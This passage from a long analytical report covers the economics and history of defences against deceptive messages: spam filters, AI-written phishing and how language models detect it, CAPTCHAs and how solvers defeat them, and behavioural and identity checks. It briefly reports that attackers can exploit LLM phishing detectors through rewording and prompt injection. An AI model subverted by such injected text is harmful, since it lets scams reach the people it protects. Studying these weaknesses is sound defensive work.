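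If AI does about as well as a skilled person, r stays roughly the same as for hand-tailored messages, while k falls from dollars to cents. In the invented example, nobody would bother to send the hand-tailored message, but a 98% filter only just makes the AI-written one unprofitable.

### Whether defenders always pay more

Checking messages can cost a defender more than sending scams costs the attackers, because the defender has to check the honest messages too. This is a more exact explanation than the common one, that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. If a check costs u and the base rate is b, the defender spends u / b for each deceptive message. The woman in the earlier example receives 36,500 messages a year, of which 36 or 37 are scams. If each check costs a tenth of a cent, her defence costs $36.50 a year. The scammers, at 10 cents a message, spend $3.65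 on her. She pays ten times as much as they do, although each check costs a hundredth of what a scam costs to send. If AI makes both sides' work ten times cheaper, the ratio stays the same.

She can spend much less by checking messages in two stages. If a simple filter examines every message for a thousandth of a cent each, and a language model examines the 400 or so flagged messages for one cent each, her bill falls to about $4.40, close to what the scammers spend. Each false alarm from the filter adds a cent to that bill and also takes up attention.

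Spam provides strong evidence of the attackers' advantage at the scale of a whole country. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) drew on infiltrations of spam networks and estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Americans alone therefore lost roughly $100 for every dollar spam earned worldwide.

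That ratio is good evidence that spam was very wasteful, but not that the defence was losing. A filter that halved spammers' revenue and left the costs unchanged would double the ratio while making people safer. Spam cost about $65 per American per year, and Rao and Reiley think it would have cost much more if firms hadn't invested in filtering. Someone deciding whether to pay for an assistant should compare its price with the losses it prevents. The scammer's spending matters to her only because it affects how many scams he sends.

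Much of the cost of defence is also shared. If a mail provider spends $100 million a year on a scam filter for 2 billion users, each user's share is 5 cents. A study of the trade in fake Twitter accounts showed how much a small shared effort can do. The researchers spent about $5,000 on some 120,000 accounts from 27 merchants, worked out what each merchant's automated registrations had in common, and gave Twitter a detector that caught 95% of such accounts with a precision above 99.99%. The detector found millions of them. Right after Twitter acted on the results, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later the figure was 50%, and the merchants had never changed their prices. One round of work disrupted the whole trade, but the merchants recovered much of their business so quickly that the defenders would have had to keep spending.

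Attackers benefit from scale too, because a trick that gets past one popular assistant works on everybody who uses it. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer who faces a single large group of vulnerable people finds it most profitable to attack 34% of them. If the same people are split into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different scam, he attacks about 2%. By the same reasoning, people would be safer with many different assistants than with one. But each assistant would have fewer users to share its costs and fewer reports of new scams to learn from, and nobody has measured how many assistants would be best.

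Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more, which is the situation that cheap AI creates. They argue that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their cases is the search for flaws in software. As a simple illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds the same share of them, and the two searches are independent. The attacker can use only the flaws that he has found and the defender hasn't:

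| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The attacker finds few flaws when both sides put in little effort. When both put in a great deal, the attacker finds nearly all the flaws, but the defender has already fixed nearly all of them. As both sides increase their effort from low to high, the defender's losses rise and then fall, so a period of rising losses wouldn't prove that the defence will eventually fail.

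Applying this to scams requires two assumptions. The first is that the defender invests as much as the attacker. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender only 50%, the attacker can use 45%. Equal investment is doubtful because the companies that could pay for a better defence often don't bear the losses. The second assumption is that the number of flaws is limited. A scam can be worded in endless ways, but there are far fewer things a scammer can ask for and ways to collect the money, which suggests that defenders should concentrate on requests and payments. However, new payment services and agents that act on their users' behalf keep adding to both. If they add flaws as fast as defenders fix them, the contest could stay near the middle of the table, where the attacker does best.

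## The record of spam filtering

Email filters and spammers have been adapting to each other for about thirty years. Spam, or unwanted mail sent in bulk, includes plain advertising as well as fraud, so only part of its history concerns deception. But spam filtering has run longer and covered more people than any other automated defence against deceptive messages.

### From keyword rules to word probabilities

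Early filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) notes that honest messages sometimes contain such words, and that spammers soon switched to "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his honest mail. But when he tightened the rules to catch the last few percent, he got more false alarms.

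He then let a program work out how suspicious each word was. He later told USENIX, an association for computing professionals, that he hadn't invented this approach, only a version that worked well and was easy to write. The program counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 honest ones. If a word appears s times per spam message and h times per honest message, its spam probability is

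p = s / (s + 2h)

Graham doubled h to make false alarms less likely. For example, a word that appears 200 times in the spam collection and 10 times in the honest one has s = 0.05 and h = 0.0025, which doubles to 0.005, so p is 91%. He set p to 99% for words found only in the spam collection, 1% for words found only in the honest one, and 40% for words found in neither.

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 50% and combines them:

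P = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / (p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …)

Graham's filter treats a message as spam if P, the probability it calculates from the message's words, is above 90%. The calculation is Bayes' rule starting from even odds, and each word multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p), where p is that word's spam probability. In Graham's mail "sex" had a probability of 97%, or odds of about 32 to 1, and "sexy" had 99%, or 99 to 1. Together they give about 3,200 to 1, or 99.97%. The formula overstates the certainty because it assumes that the words are independent evidence, which these two clearly aren't.

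Innocent words count as much as suspicious ones. "Describe" had never appeared in Graham's spam, so his filter gave it a 1% spam probability. Adding one such word to the message would cut the odds to 32 to 1, and a second would cut them to about 1 to 3, letting the message through. A spammer who knew which words appeared in the recipient's honest mail could therefore pad his message with them. One spam got past Graham's filter because it happened to mention a friend's name and three programming languages that came up in his own mail. He wanted each person's filter to learn from that person's own mail, so that spammers couldn't tune one message to get past every filter.

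Padding also works on newer detectors. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports tests in which chosen words or sentences were added to spam to fool detectors built on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. The detectors missed all of the spam when the additions came at the very start of the email, and missed less of it when they came later.

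Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no honest mail. Even if he tested it on all 4,000 honest messages, its true false alarm rate could have been as high as about 1 in 1,300. He predicted that filters like his would reduce spam to bland notes with a link, which would draw so few responses that spammers would give up. Spam instead kept growing for years, probably because sending it cost so little that spammers could profit from a tiny response rate.

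### Disguised words, pictures and links

A filter that learns from examples can treat a fixed disguise such as "V1agra" as evidence of spam, since honest people don't write it. But a disguise that changes every time produces words that weren't in the filter's examples, and Graham's program scored such words as slightly innocent. By 2023 spammers were replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and mathematical notation. Amadeo recalls in *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years* (2023) that such messages regularly reached his inbox in the first half of that year. Google responded with RETVec, a small neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) that treats words as similar if they look similar. Google reported that RETVec improved spam detection by 38% over the earlier system and cut the false alarm rate by 19.4%.

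Spammers also put their text into pictures to evade filters that read words. Pictures made up 16.3% of spam in early 2009, according to Kaspersky's *Spam evolution*. When filter makers began to recognise known pictures, spammers distorted each copy slightly. Filters also blocked messages that linked to known spam sites, so spammers used link-shortening services to give every message its own address, or sent readers through legitimate websites they had hacked, according to Kaspersky's *Spam Evolution 2011*. In 2019 Google added neural networks that caught picture spam and hidden content. Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, reported that they blocked about 100 million more messages a day.

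### Evidence about the sender

Filters can also judge a message by where it comes from. A provider records which computers and domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) have sent spam before, and distrusts their mail. Spammers evaded this by sending from thousands of infected home computers, as Storm's operators did, because most of those machines had no bad record. They also registered new domains, and Kumaran mentions some that they used to hide a little spam among legitimate traffic.

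Large providers can also pool reports from all their users, which Graham's personal filter couldn't do. By 2009 Google's business filtering service covered more than 50,000 companies and 15 million users, and it handled over three billion connections a day, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009).

Reputation is useful only if senders can't borrow somebody else's name, and email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now deal with this:

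- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- DKIM adds a digital signature. The domain's owner publishes the key for checking it, so the receiver can tell that the domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
- DMARC connects these checks to the address the reader sees. Without it, a scammer could pass SPF for his own domain while the "From" line showed a bank's address. The domain's owner also states whether receivers should deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails.

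Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three, offer easy unsubscribing and keep complaints low. Google applies the rules to anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. It later said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail had fallen by 65%. The rules probably stopped much crude impersonation, but a domain's owner can satisfy them with a policy that tells receivers to deliver mail even if it fails the checks. Scammers can also authenticate their own domains. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes attackers who posed as health insurers from lookalike domains ending in "-insurance" or "-med". Spam's share of all mail rose slightly in 2024 and fell back in 2025, so the new rules had no obvious effect on it.

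### Takedowns and the long decline

In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets, or networks of infected computers. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately. But the spammers moved elsewhere, and in the first three months of 2009 spam made up about 87% of all email, roughly five percentage points above the 2008 average, according to Kaspersky.

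Later takedowns reduced spam more. Cisco's *Spam Hits Three Year High Water Mark* attributes a substantial drop in spam to the closure of the Rustock botnet in 2011 and Grum in 2012, but by early 2014 the volume was at its highest since late 2010. According to Kaspersky, operators who survived the closures of 2010 and 2011 tried to attract less attention and sent smaller, better-targeted mailings. So takedowns reduced the volume for a time, but may also have encouraged mail that is harder to filter.

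Kaspersky's *Spam Evolution 2009* gives the highest spam share in the company's yearly series, which continues with reports such as *Spam evolution 2013* and *Spam in 2014*. The last column of the table converts each share into the number of spam messages per legitimate message.

| Year | Spam as a share of all mail | Spam messages per honest message |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| 2010 | 82.2% | 4.6 |
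| 2011 | 80.3% | 4.1 |
| 2012 | 72.1% | 2.6 |
| 2013 | 69.6% | 2.3 |
| 2014 | 66.8% | 2.0 |
| 2015 | 55.3% | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 48.6% | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 45.6% | 0.8 |
| 2024 | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 45.0% | 0.8 |

Filters were only one cause of the decline. Kaspersky's *Spam in 2012* (2013) attributes that year's record fall mainly to better protection, since nearly every mail system by then had a filter and many providers had made DKIM signatures mandatory. But according to TechCityNG, the steep fall in 2015 came as honest businesses moved their advertising to social networks and coupon services. That fall is therefore little evidence of how well filters cope with criminals. The remaining spam was also more dangerous. The share of all mail with a malicious attachment rose from 0.85% in 2009 to 3.8% in 2011, and was still 3.2% in 2013.

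The share of email counted as spam varies widely between security companies. For 2024, Help Net Security's *Nine out of ten emails are spam* reports that VIPRE classed nine in ten emails as spam, while TechRadar's *Over 400 million unwanted and malicious emails were received by businesses* gives Hornetsecurity's figure of 36.9% for business email. The companies have different customers and define spam differently, so their figures are mainly useful for tracking trends within one company's data.

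A falling share of spam doesn't mean fewer attacks either. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2022* reports that the company's software blocked 508 million attempts to open phishing links that year. The count rose to 710 million in the 2023 report and 893 million in the 2024 report, then fell to 554 million in 2025. The drop may partly reflect a smaller customer base, because the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024.

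### What Gmail's 99.9% can show

Google has claimed since about 2015 that Gmail blocks about 99.9% of spam. Kumaran wrote "more than 99.9 percent" in 2019, when Gmail had 1.5 billion users, and *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) gave the same figure when it had over 2.5 billion users.

The improvements Google announced in the meantime can't be improvements in that percentage. Wen reports that a new language model, trained on spam, phishing and malware, blocks 20% more spam. A filter that already blocks 99.9% could block only about 0.1% more of the same mail, so the 20% must refer to a larger volume, a particular kind of spam, or one part of the system. The same goes for RETVec's 38%. Kumaran implies that the extra 100 million messages Gmail blocked each day came from the 0.1% that had been getting through. If so, Gmail was receiving at least 100 billion unwanted messages a day,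 or 67 for every user, which seems high. The figures may all be accurate, but readers can't combine them without knowing what Google counted.

Easy spam also inflates the percentage. Suppose a provider receives a million crude spams, all of which it blocks, and 2,000 tailored scams, half of which it misses. It blocks 99.9% overall. If both numbers double the next year and the filter performs as before, the provider can still report 99.9%, but 2,000 scams reach people instead of 1,000.

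Those scams may also be more convincing. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,700 people. The emails that a language model tailored with information from the web got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. If all the scams in the invented example improved that much, people would click about six times as often, but the provider's percentage would stay the same. "More than 99.9%" is also a wide range, since a filter that blocks 99.99% lets through a tenth as much as one that blocks 99.9%.

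Wen's most useful figure is that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, although mail traffic had surged. This is fairly good evidence that the new models helped, but people report only the scams they recognise, so better-written scams would also lower the count.

Few outsiders have measured Gmail's spam filtering. In the Storm study, Kanich and colleagues found that under 0.01% of the pharmacy spam reached their Gmail inboxes. This supports Google's claim, but only for one crude campaign in 2008.

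### Mail written by AI

The best estimate of how much spam AI now writes comes from Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They studied unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Since nobody can be sure from reading an email who wrote it, they assumed that people wrote everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted any of those emails that a detector labelled as AI-written as a false alarm, and used the false alarms to judge how far to trust the detector on later emails.

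By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of the spam, but only 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The AI-written emails were more formal than the others and had fewer mistakes, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of one another, and the researchers think spammers were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks.

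Asaf Cidon, one of the study's Columbia researchers, told TechRepublic in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that AI-written spam was not yet a concern as long as it remained text. But his student Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that AI's polish makes spam harder to detect.

Industry estimates of AI's share of phishing vary more widely. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* cites a figure of 83% for phishing emails. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* puts AI-written phishing at 1% to 4% of detected attacks until late 2025, then at 56% of the threats that got past filters in December. The size of the jump is uncertain because the earlier share covers attacks that filters detected, while the later one covers attacks they missed. But if AI wrote most of what got through, filters were doing worse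 against AI-written attacks than against other attacks.

Laboratory tests show that detectors that aren't updated do worse on AI-written phishing than on human-written phishing. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten ready-made detectors on both kinds, scoring each from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. Nine did worse on the AI-written phishing. The best of them on human-written phishing, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin, a free filter in use since the early 2000s, fell from 0.45 to 0.31. Part of the drop may come from other differences between the collections of emails.

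Two of the team's experiments avoid that problem. In one, several language models wrote phishing emails from the same prompts. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the emails DeepSeek wrote, while another detector caught 87.8% of them. In the other, the researchers reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and the number the detectors caught depended on the method. With the freest rewording, the emails that two of the best detectors missed were much less likely to press the reader or ask for a login openly, though they still made these requests in milder words.

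Large language models cope better. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, took 3,300 real emails, had AI write six variants of each, and asked two models to sort all 23,100 into phishing, spam and valid mail:

| Model and what it saw | Phishing judged valid | Valid mail judged phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, text only | 1,190 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text only | 33 | 398 |
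| Gemini 3.1 Pro, also sender, links and attachment names | 13 | 215 |

Qwen, the older model, did worse on the reworded emails than on the originals. Gemini did as well or up to two points better, so rewording alone didn't help the emails evade it. Gemini also consistently classified one supposed phishing email as legitimate. That email turned out to be a genuine inquiry from a researcher, mislabelled years earlier.

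But Gemini still flagged more than 1% of the valid emails as phishing, even with the extra information. That is about the rate at which the woman with 100 messages a day got a false warning every day. Both models also classified most of the ordinary spam as valid, and Gemini recognised only 29% of it from the text. Whether an advert is unwanted depends on the recipient, so user reports remain useful. The test may also slightly overstate Gemini's performance, since another Gemini model had invented many of the links and attachment names.

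Attackers who target the language model itself are harder to stop. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 detected phishing with over 90% accuracy, but that attackers could exploit them by rewording emails, writing in other languages or using prompt injection.

### Why filters held, and what gets past them

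Filters have coped with bulk spam largely because sending in bulk creates evidence. A spammer who writes to ten million people needs many computers, sends many similar messages, and links to a few websites. Thousands of recipients complain within hours. AI removes the similarity between messages, and Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that security teams now see thousands of web addresses and files that attackers use only once, which makes blocklists less useful. Filters can still use the sender's record and users' complaints. Graham thought spammers' weak point was that they "have to deliver their message", and this is still true of scammers who use AI.

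A fraudster who writes to one accountant leaves much less evidence. In Help Net Security's report, 18% of the malicious emails in 2025 were simple conversation. These emails typically ask the reader to reply or take a routine step, so a filter has no link or file to check. Some attackers invent an earlier exchange between colleagues and forward it to the victim. These fakes lacked technical details that a real email thread contains, according to Kaspersky's report on 2025, so an assistant could check whether those details are present.

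Other attackers send scams through trusted services. A scammer can fill in a Google Forms survey with the victim's address, and Google's servers then email the victim a copy containing the scam. Others typed their message into the organisation name field on OpenAI's platform and invited victims to join. These emails pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because they do come from Google or OpenAI. Attackers also put QR codes in PDF attachments. Filters may not read the codes, and victims open the links on their phones.

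The most troubling change is that email increasingly serves only to start a fraud. Kaspersky (2026) reports that attackers lure people into messaging apps or get them to call a fraudulent number. One group sent Google Calendar invitations that contained little more than a WhatsApp number. Wen describes fake invoices designed to make the recipient phone to dispute the charge. A scammer who places an advert on a social network needs no email. The mail provider can't follow any of these conversations, and its figures can't show how much fraud has moved to other channels, because a short note with a phone number may pass as legitimate mail.

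Most of the record also comes from companies that sell or run the filters, and even official figures often originate with them. *Spam Survey 2009*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that providers delivered under 5% of mail traffic to mailboxes, based on what 100 providers reported about themselves.

Independent counts of phishing are also incomplete. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.8 million phishing sites in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million of 2024, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. In June 2026 it counted 425,808, the most in any month since April 2023. The number of phishing email campaigns it recorded fell by more than half between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then recovered. But APWG warns that mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it, which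 protects the users but makes attacks harder for anyone outside the mail companies to count.

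## The record of CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that tell people from programs, for example by asking a visitor to type a distorted word or click every bus in a grid of photographs. Without them, a program can open thousands of accounts in minutes, which scammers can use to send messages and pose as other people. CAPTCHAs are nearly as old as spam filters, and attackers adapted to both. But programs now get past the most widely used CAPTCHA more than 90% of the time, and its makers increasingly rely on other evidence that a visitor is human.

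### A test built on an unsolved problem

The search engine AltaVista introduced the first such test in 1997, according to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM. *CAPTCHA* (2003), by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, gave the idea an exact definition. It borrowed from cryptography, where a code is safe only while nobody can quickly solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. It replaced the mathematical problem with an unsolved problem in AI, such as reading distorted text. Under this definition, at least a share α of people must pass the test with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must amount to a solution of an AI problem that researchers agree is hard.

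CAPTCHAs were attractive because a test that worked would keep programs out of websites, and a program that broke it would solve a useful AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues didn't expect any one puzzle to last, noting that researchers had eventually solved most precisely stated and publicised AI problems, such as chess. But a website could switch to a new puzzle once programs could solve the old one, and the breakthrough wouldn't undo its past decisions about whom to admit.

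They also required the program that makes the puzzles to be public, so that an attacker knows everything except the random choices used to make each puzzle. A test that drew its questions from a secret book wouldn't qualify, because anyone who got the book could pass without any advance in AI.

### Distorted text

By 2005, programs recognised single distorted letters better than people did. Designers responded by crowding the letters together, which made it hard for programs to tell where one ended and the next began. This worked for several years. In 2009 a programmer released a solver for reCAPTCHA, a popular CAPTCHA service. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that it solved 18% of the puzzles then in use, compared with 75–90% for people. The service soon changed its puzzles, and the programmer didn't update the solver.

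Motoyama and colleagues concluded that careful defenders had largely won the contest against solving software. With CAPTCHAs, the website makes new puzzles and the attacker has the harder job of recognising them, which reverses the usual roles in computer security. If a new solver cost $10,000 to write and got 30% of answers right, an attacker would have to use it 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people to solve the puzzles, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before that.

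The next surveys were less favourable to the defenders. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tested one program on the puzzles of 15 popular websites and services, and it broke 13 of the 15 designs. They counted a design as broken if the program solved at least 1% of its puzzles, since a program can retry thousands of times. The program solved about 25% of Wikipedia's puzzles and at least half of those from five other sites, but it failed on Google's and reCAPTCHA's.

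In *The End is Nigh* (2014), Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues reported a program that did not need adjusting for each new design. It solved 22% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles from 2013, 51% of eBay's and 5% of Yahoo's. Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the 2011 paper's web page that its advice to designers is obsolete. Also in 2014, Google, which owned reCAPTCHA, announced that a neural network it had built to read house numbers in Street View photographs could read reCAPTCHA's hardest distorted text over 99% of the time.

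### Image grids

By then Google had begun asking people to pick out pictures instead. In a typical puzzle, the user sees nine photographs and selects all those with a fire hydrant, or sees one photograph cut into 16 squares and selects those that contain part of a motorcycle. In 2016 a program solved 71% of these puzzles.

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, raised the success rate of automated solvers to 100%. They found no significant difference between the number of puzzles their program had to solve to get through and the number people had to solve. They tested the program on Google's demonstration page, which may be easier to pass than a busy commercial site.

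Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, went further by including real login pages among their 500 attempts. Their program succeeded in 92.6% of the attempts, typically after three puzzles and 57 seconds. It ran on an ordinary laptop and used free image-recognition models that had not been trained on CAPTCHAs. In a second experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial AI model, only written instructions. It solved 95.5% of the puzzles with separate photographs and 50.5% of those with a single photograph divided into parts. It was often too slow on live pages, because a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes, but an attacker no longer needs to know how to program.

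### Agents and newer puzzles

Designers have also tried puzzles that demand more than recognition, such as dragging a jigsaw piece into place or clicking icons in a given order. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested AI agents on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of them, far more than the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3.

A year later the gap had narrowed, although on a different set of puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on uncluttered pages. It read every distorted text correctly but solved only 55.5% of the puzzles that involved clicking icons in order. Its average fell to 79% on pages with distracting material, and to 62% on harder versions of five of the types.

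Song and colleagues then ran eight of the ten types again, and this time an agent passed only if its clicks and drags also fitted the way a person would solve the puzzle. Success fell steeply for the three strongest agents:

| Agent | Correct answer is enough | Behaviour must fit too |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 26% |

These results suggest that websites can now tell people from AI agents better by how they solve a puzzle than by whether they solve it. But this will not last as long as the results imply, because nobody had trained these agents to move a mouse like a person, and stronger models have since come out. Mauro Migliardi, a computer scientist at the University of Padua, told Communications of the ACM that AI can already imitate people's natural keyboard and mouse movements.

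### Buying the answers

Attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so they have never needed software that could solve them. In the market that Motoyama and colleagues studied, a customer's program sent each puzzle to a service, which passed it to a worker in a low-wage country and returned the answer. Eight services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 puzzles. Most got 86–89% of their answers right, with a median wait of 14 seconds. Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to 50–75 cents in 2010.

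The workers also learned new puzzles quickly. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a puzzle that asked people to pick out the cats from a set of pets, and within five weeks a service was selling answers to it at $4 per 1,000. Only 46.5% of the answers were right, but that was enough for an attacker who could buy more.

Motoyama and colleagues treated a CAPTCHA as a small cost to the attacker. If a spam message earns $0.00001 on average and solving the CAPTCHA for a new email account costs $0.001, the spammer has to send 100 messages from the account to break even. The website can make this unprofitable without preventing sign-ups by closing each account before it has sent 100 messages, and it can save its more intrusive checks for accounts that look suspicious. Google did something like this when it began asking some new users for a code sent to their phones. Gmail accounts had sold for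 about $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, and anecdotal evidence suggests they then became hard to buy at any price.

In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues later studied what customers of these services wanted by posing as workers on two of them for 92 days. They received 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. About 60% of the requests targeted Twitter, mostly to create automated accounts, and others were for getting concert tickets or visa appointments. Prices were still only $1 to $4 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, and the free solver of 2026 removes even that charge, at least for reCAPTCHA.

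### Why the puzzles lost

The advantage Motoyama and colleagues saw for defenders in 2010 depended on attackers having to write a new solver for each puzzle. General image models ended that advantage. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program accepts any object the puzzle names, so an attacker would not have to change it if Google swapped buses for tractors. The tools used against spam filters have improved in similar ways, but the filters have held up better, for three reasons.

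Attackers can see almost everything they need to beat a CAPTCHA. They can collect thousands of puzzles, label the answers and perfect a solver before they attack anybody. Spammers can test drafts on their own accounts, but a spam filter also uses the sender's record and other people's complaints, which spammers can't change.

The attacker can also easily try again. If a program solves 43.5% of puzzles and each attempt is independent, it has about a 94% chance of solving at least one puzzle in five attempts. Some websites block an internet address after five to seven failures, but an attacker can rent more addresses. Failed spam, by contrast, often damages the reputation of the machines and domains that sent it.

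The third reason is that a CAPTCHA can be no harder than ordinary people will tolerate. It is the most important reason because better design cannot remove this limit. In 2014, Bursztein and colleagues tested both people and their program on text puzzles with letters crowded increasingly close together. By the time the program's success rate had fallen close to zero, fewer than 20% of people's answers were right. Even ordinary puzzles exclude some people. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that people often struggled with them, that the audio versions were especially hard, and that non-native speakers of English were generally slower.

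Von Ahn and colleagues proposed asking for more puzzles as programs improved. A program that solves 10% of puzzles has only a 1% chance of solving two in a row. They showed that a long enough test can widen any gap between the success rates of people and programs, however small, to whatever size the website wants. But the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1 / (β − η)², where β is the share that people solve and η the share that the program solves, so halving the gap makes the test about four times as long.

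Suppose people solve 90% of puzzles, each takes 14 seconds, and the website wants to admit at least 95% of people and at most 5% of programs:

| Share of puzzles the program solves | Puzzles needed | Time each person spends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 42 seconds |
| 50% | 13 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | about 135 | over half an hour |
| 90% | no number is enough | – |

Most visitors would leave long before the 135th puzzle. A spam filter doesn't have this limit, because its users don't have to pass a test and it can use evidence that no person could take in.

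The same limit would apply to any defensive assistant that relied on people doing something machines can't. If the assistant in the earlier example asked the brother to prove he was human by singing a line of a song, the test would help only until voice generators could sing.

### Behaviour instead of puzzles

In 2013, Google began judging visitors by their behaviour. Clicking its box labelled "I'm not a robot" starts a check of evidence such as cookies, browsing history and mouse movements, and only visitors who seem suspicious get a puzzle. A version released in 2018, reCAPTCHA v3, shows no box. It gives each visitor a score between 0 (probably a program) and 1 (probably a person), and the website decides how to use the score. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, released a similar product in 2022.

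These checks stop some programs that can solve the puzzles. Plesner and colleagues' program passed about 20 times from one internet address, but reCAPTCHA then sent it so many puzzles that they stopped the run at around 200. The program could continue when they changed its address for every visit. In Sivakorn and Gottlieb's 37 failed sessions, reCAPTCHA typically kept sending puzzles until the program reached its limit of 20. They attribute this to the risk score, but the program's weakness at single-photograph puzzles probably contributed, because in nearly all the failed sessions at least half the puzzles were of that kind.

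Many websites lose part of the benefit of scoring visitors. Because a real person may get a low score, they offer low-scoring visitors a picture puzzle, which a program can solve. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link in the defence.

The services that sell human answers have also adapted. Nguyen and colleagues found that a worker's browser can now pose as a visitor to the target website and use the attacker's internet address. The worker's real behaviour earns the score, and the attacker's program then uses it. Tests that score behaviour without setting a puzzle are therefore open to the same abuse as puzzles.

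Scoring behaviour also takes away some of honest people's privacy and access. The CAPTCHA company's code can watch everything a visitor does on the page. People who delete their cookies or hide their IP address look more like programs, and those with too little browsing history may be shut out of services they need. According to Communications of the ACM, such systems often make no allowance for slow responses or for the unusual behaviour of some disabled and neurodivergent people.

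### Proving the device or the person

Device attestation replaces the puzzle with a hardware check. A chip in a phone or computer signs a statement that the device is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software, and the website verifies the signature. A better image model doesn't help the attacker, who now has to obtain real devices. But the signature doesn't show who is operating the device, which could be an AI agent or a hired worker. The method also excludes people whose devices are too old or run unapproved software, and it gives manufacturers some control over who may use the web.

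Proof-of-personhood schemes try to verify that each account belongs to a different person. CanDID, which the Cornell computer scientist Ari Juels and others proposed in 2020, would use a document such as a driving licence to issue a credential that doesn't reveal its owner's name. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead. One worker can solve CAPTCHAs for thousands of accounts, but if a website allowed only one account per credential, a scammer who wanted 1,000 accounts would have to buy or steal 1,000 people's credentials.

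Juels concedes that CanDID can't show whether a person or an AI system is using the credential, and says its benefit is greater accountability. Other drawbacks depend on the type of proof. A scheme based on official documents leaves out people who have none. A large collection of biometric data is a target for thieves, and people whose data is stolen can't replace their eyes or fingerprints. Migliardi also warns that someone who uses the same credential on many websites could gradually leave a trail that identifies them.

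Personal agents raise a further difficulty, because a website may now want to admit some programs, such as an agent that books a visa appointment for its user. Human visitors can also have dishonest purposes, as when a worker solves puzzles for a ticket tout. Kevin Gosschalk, whose company Arkose Labs sells verification systems, told Communications of the ACM that defenders should stop trying to work out whether a visitor is human and concentrate on preventing bad behaviour.

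## The record of antivirus software

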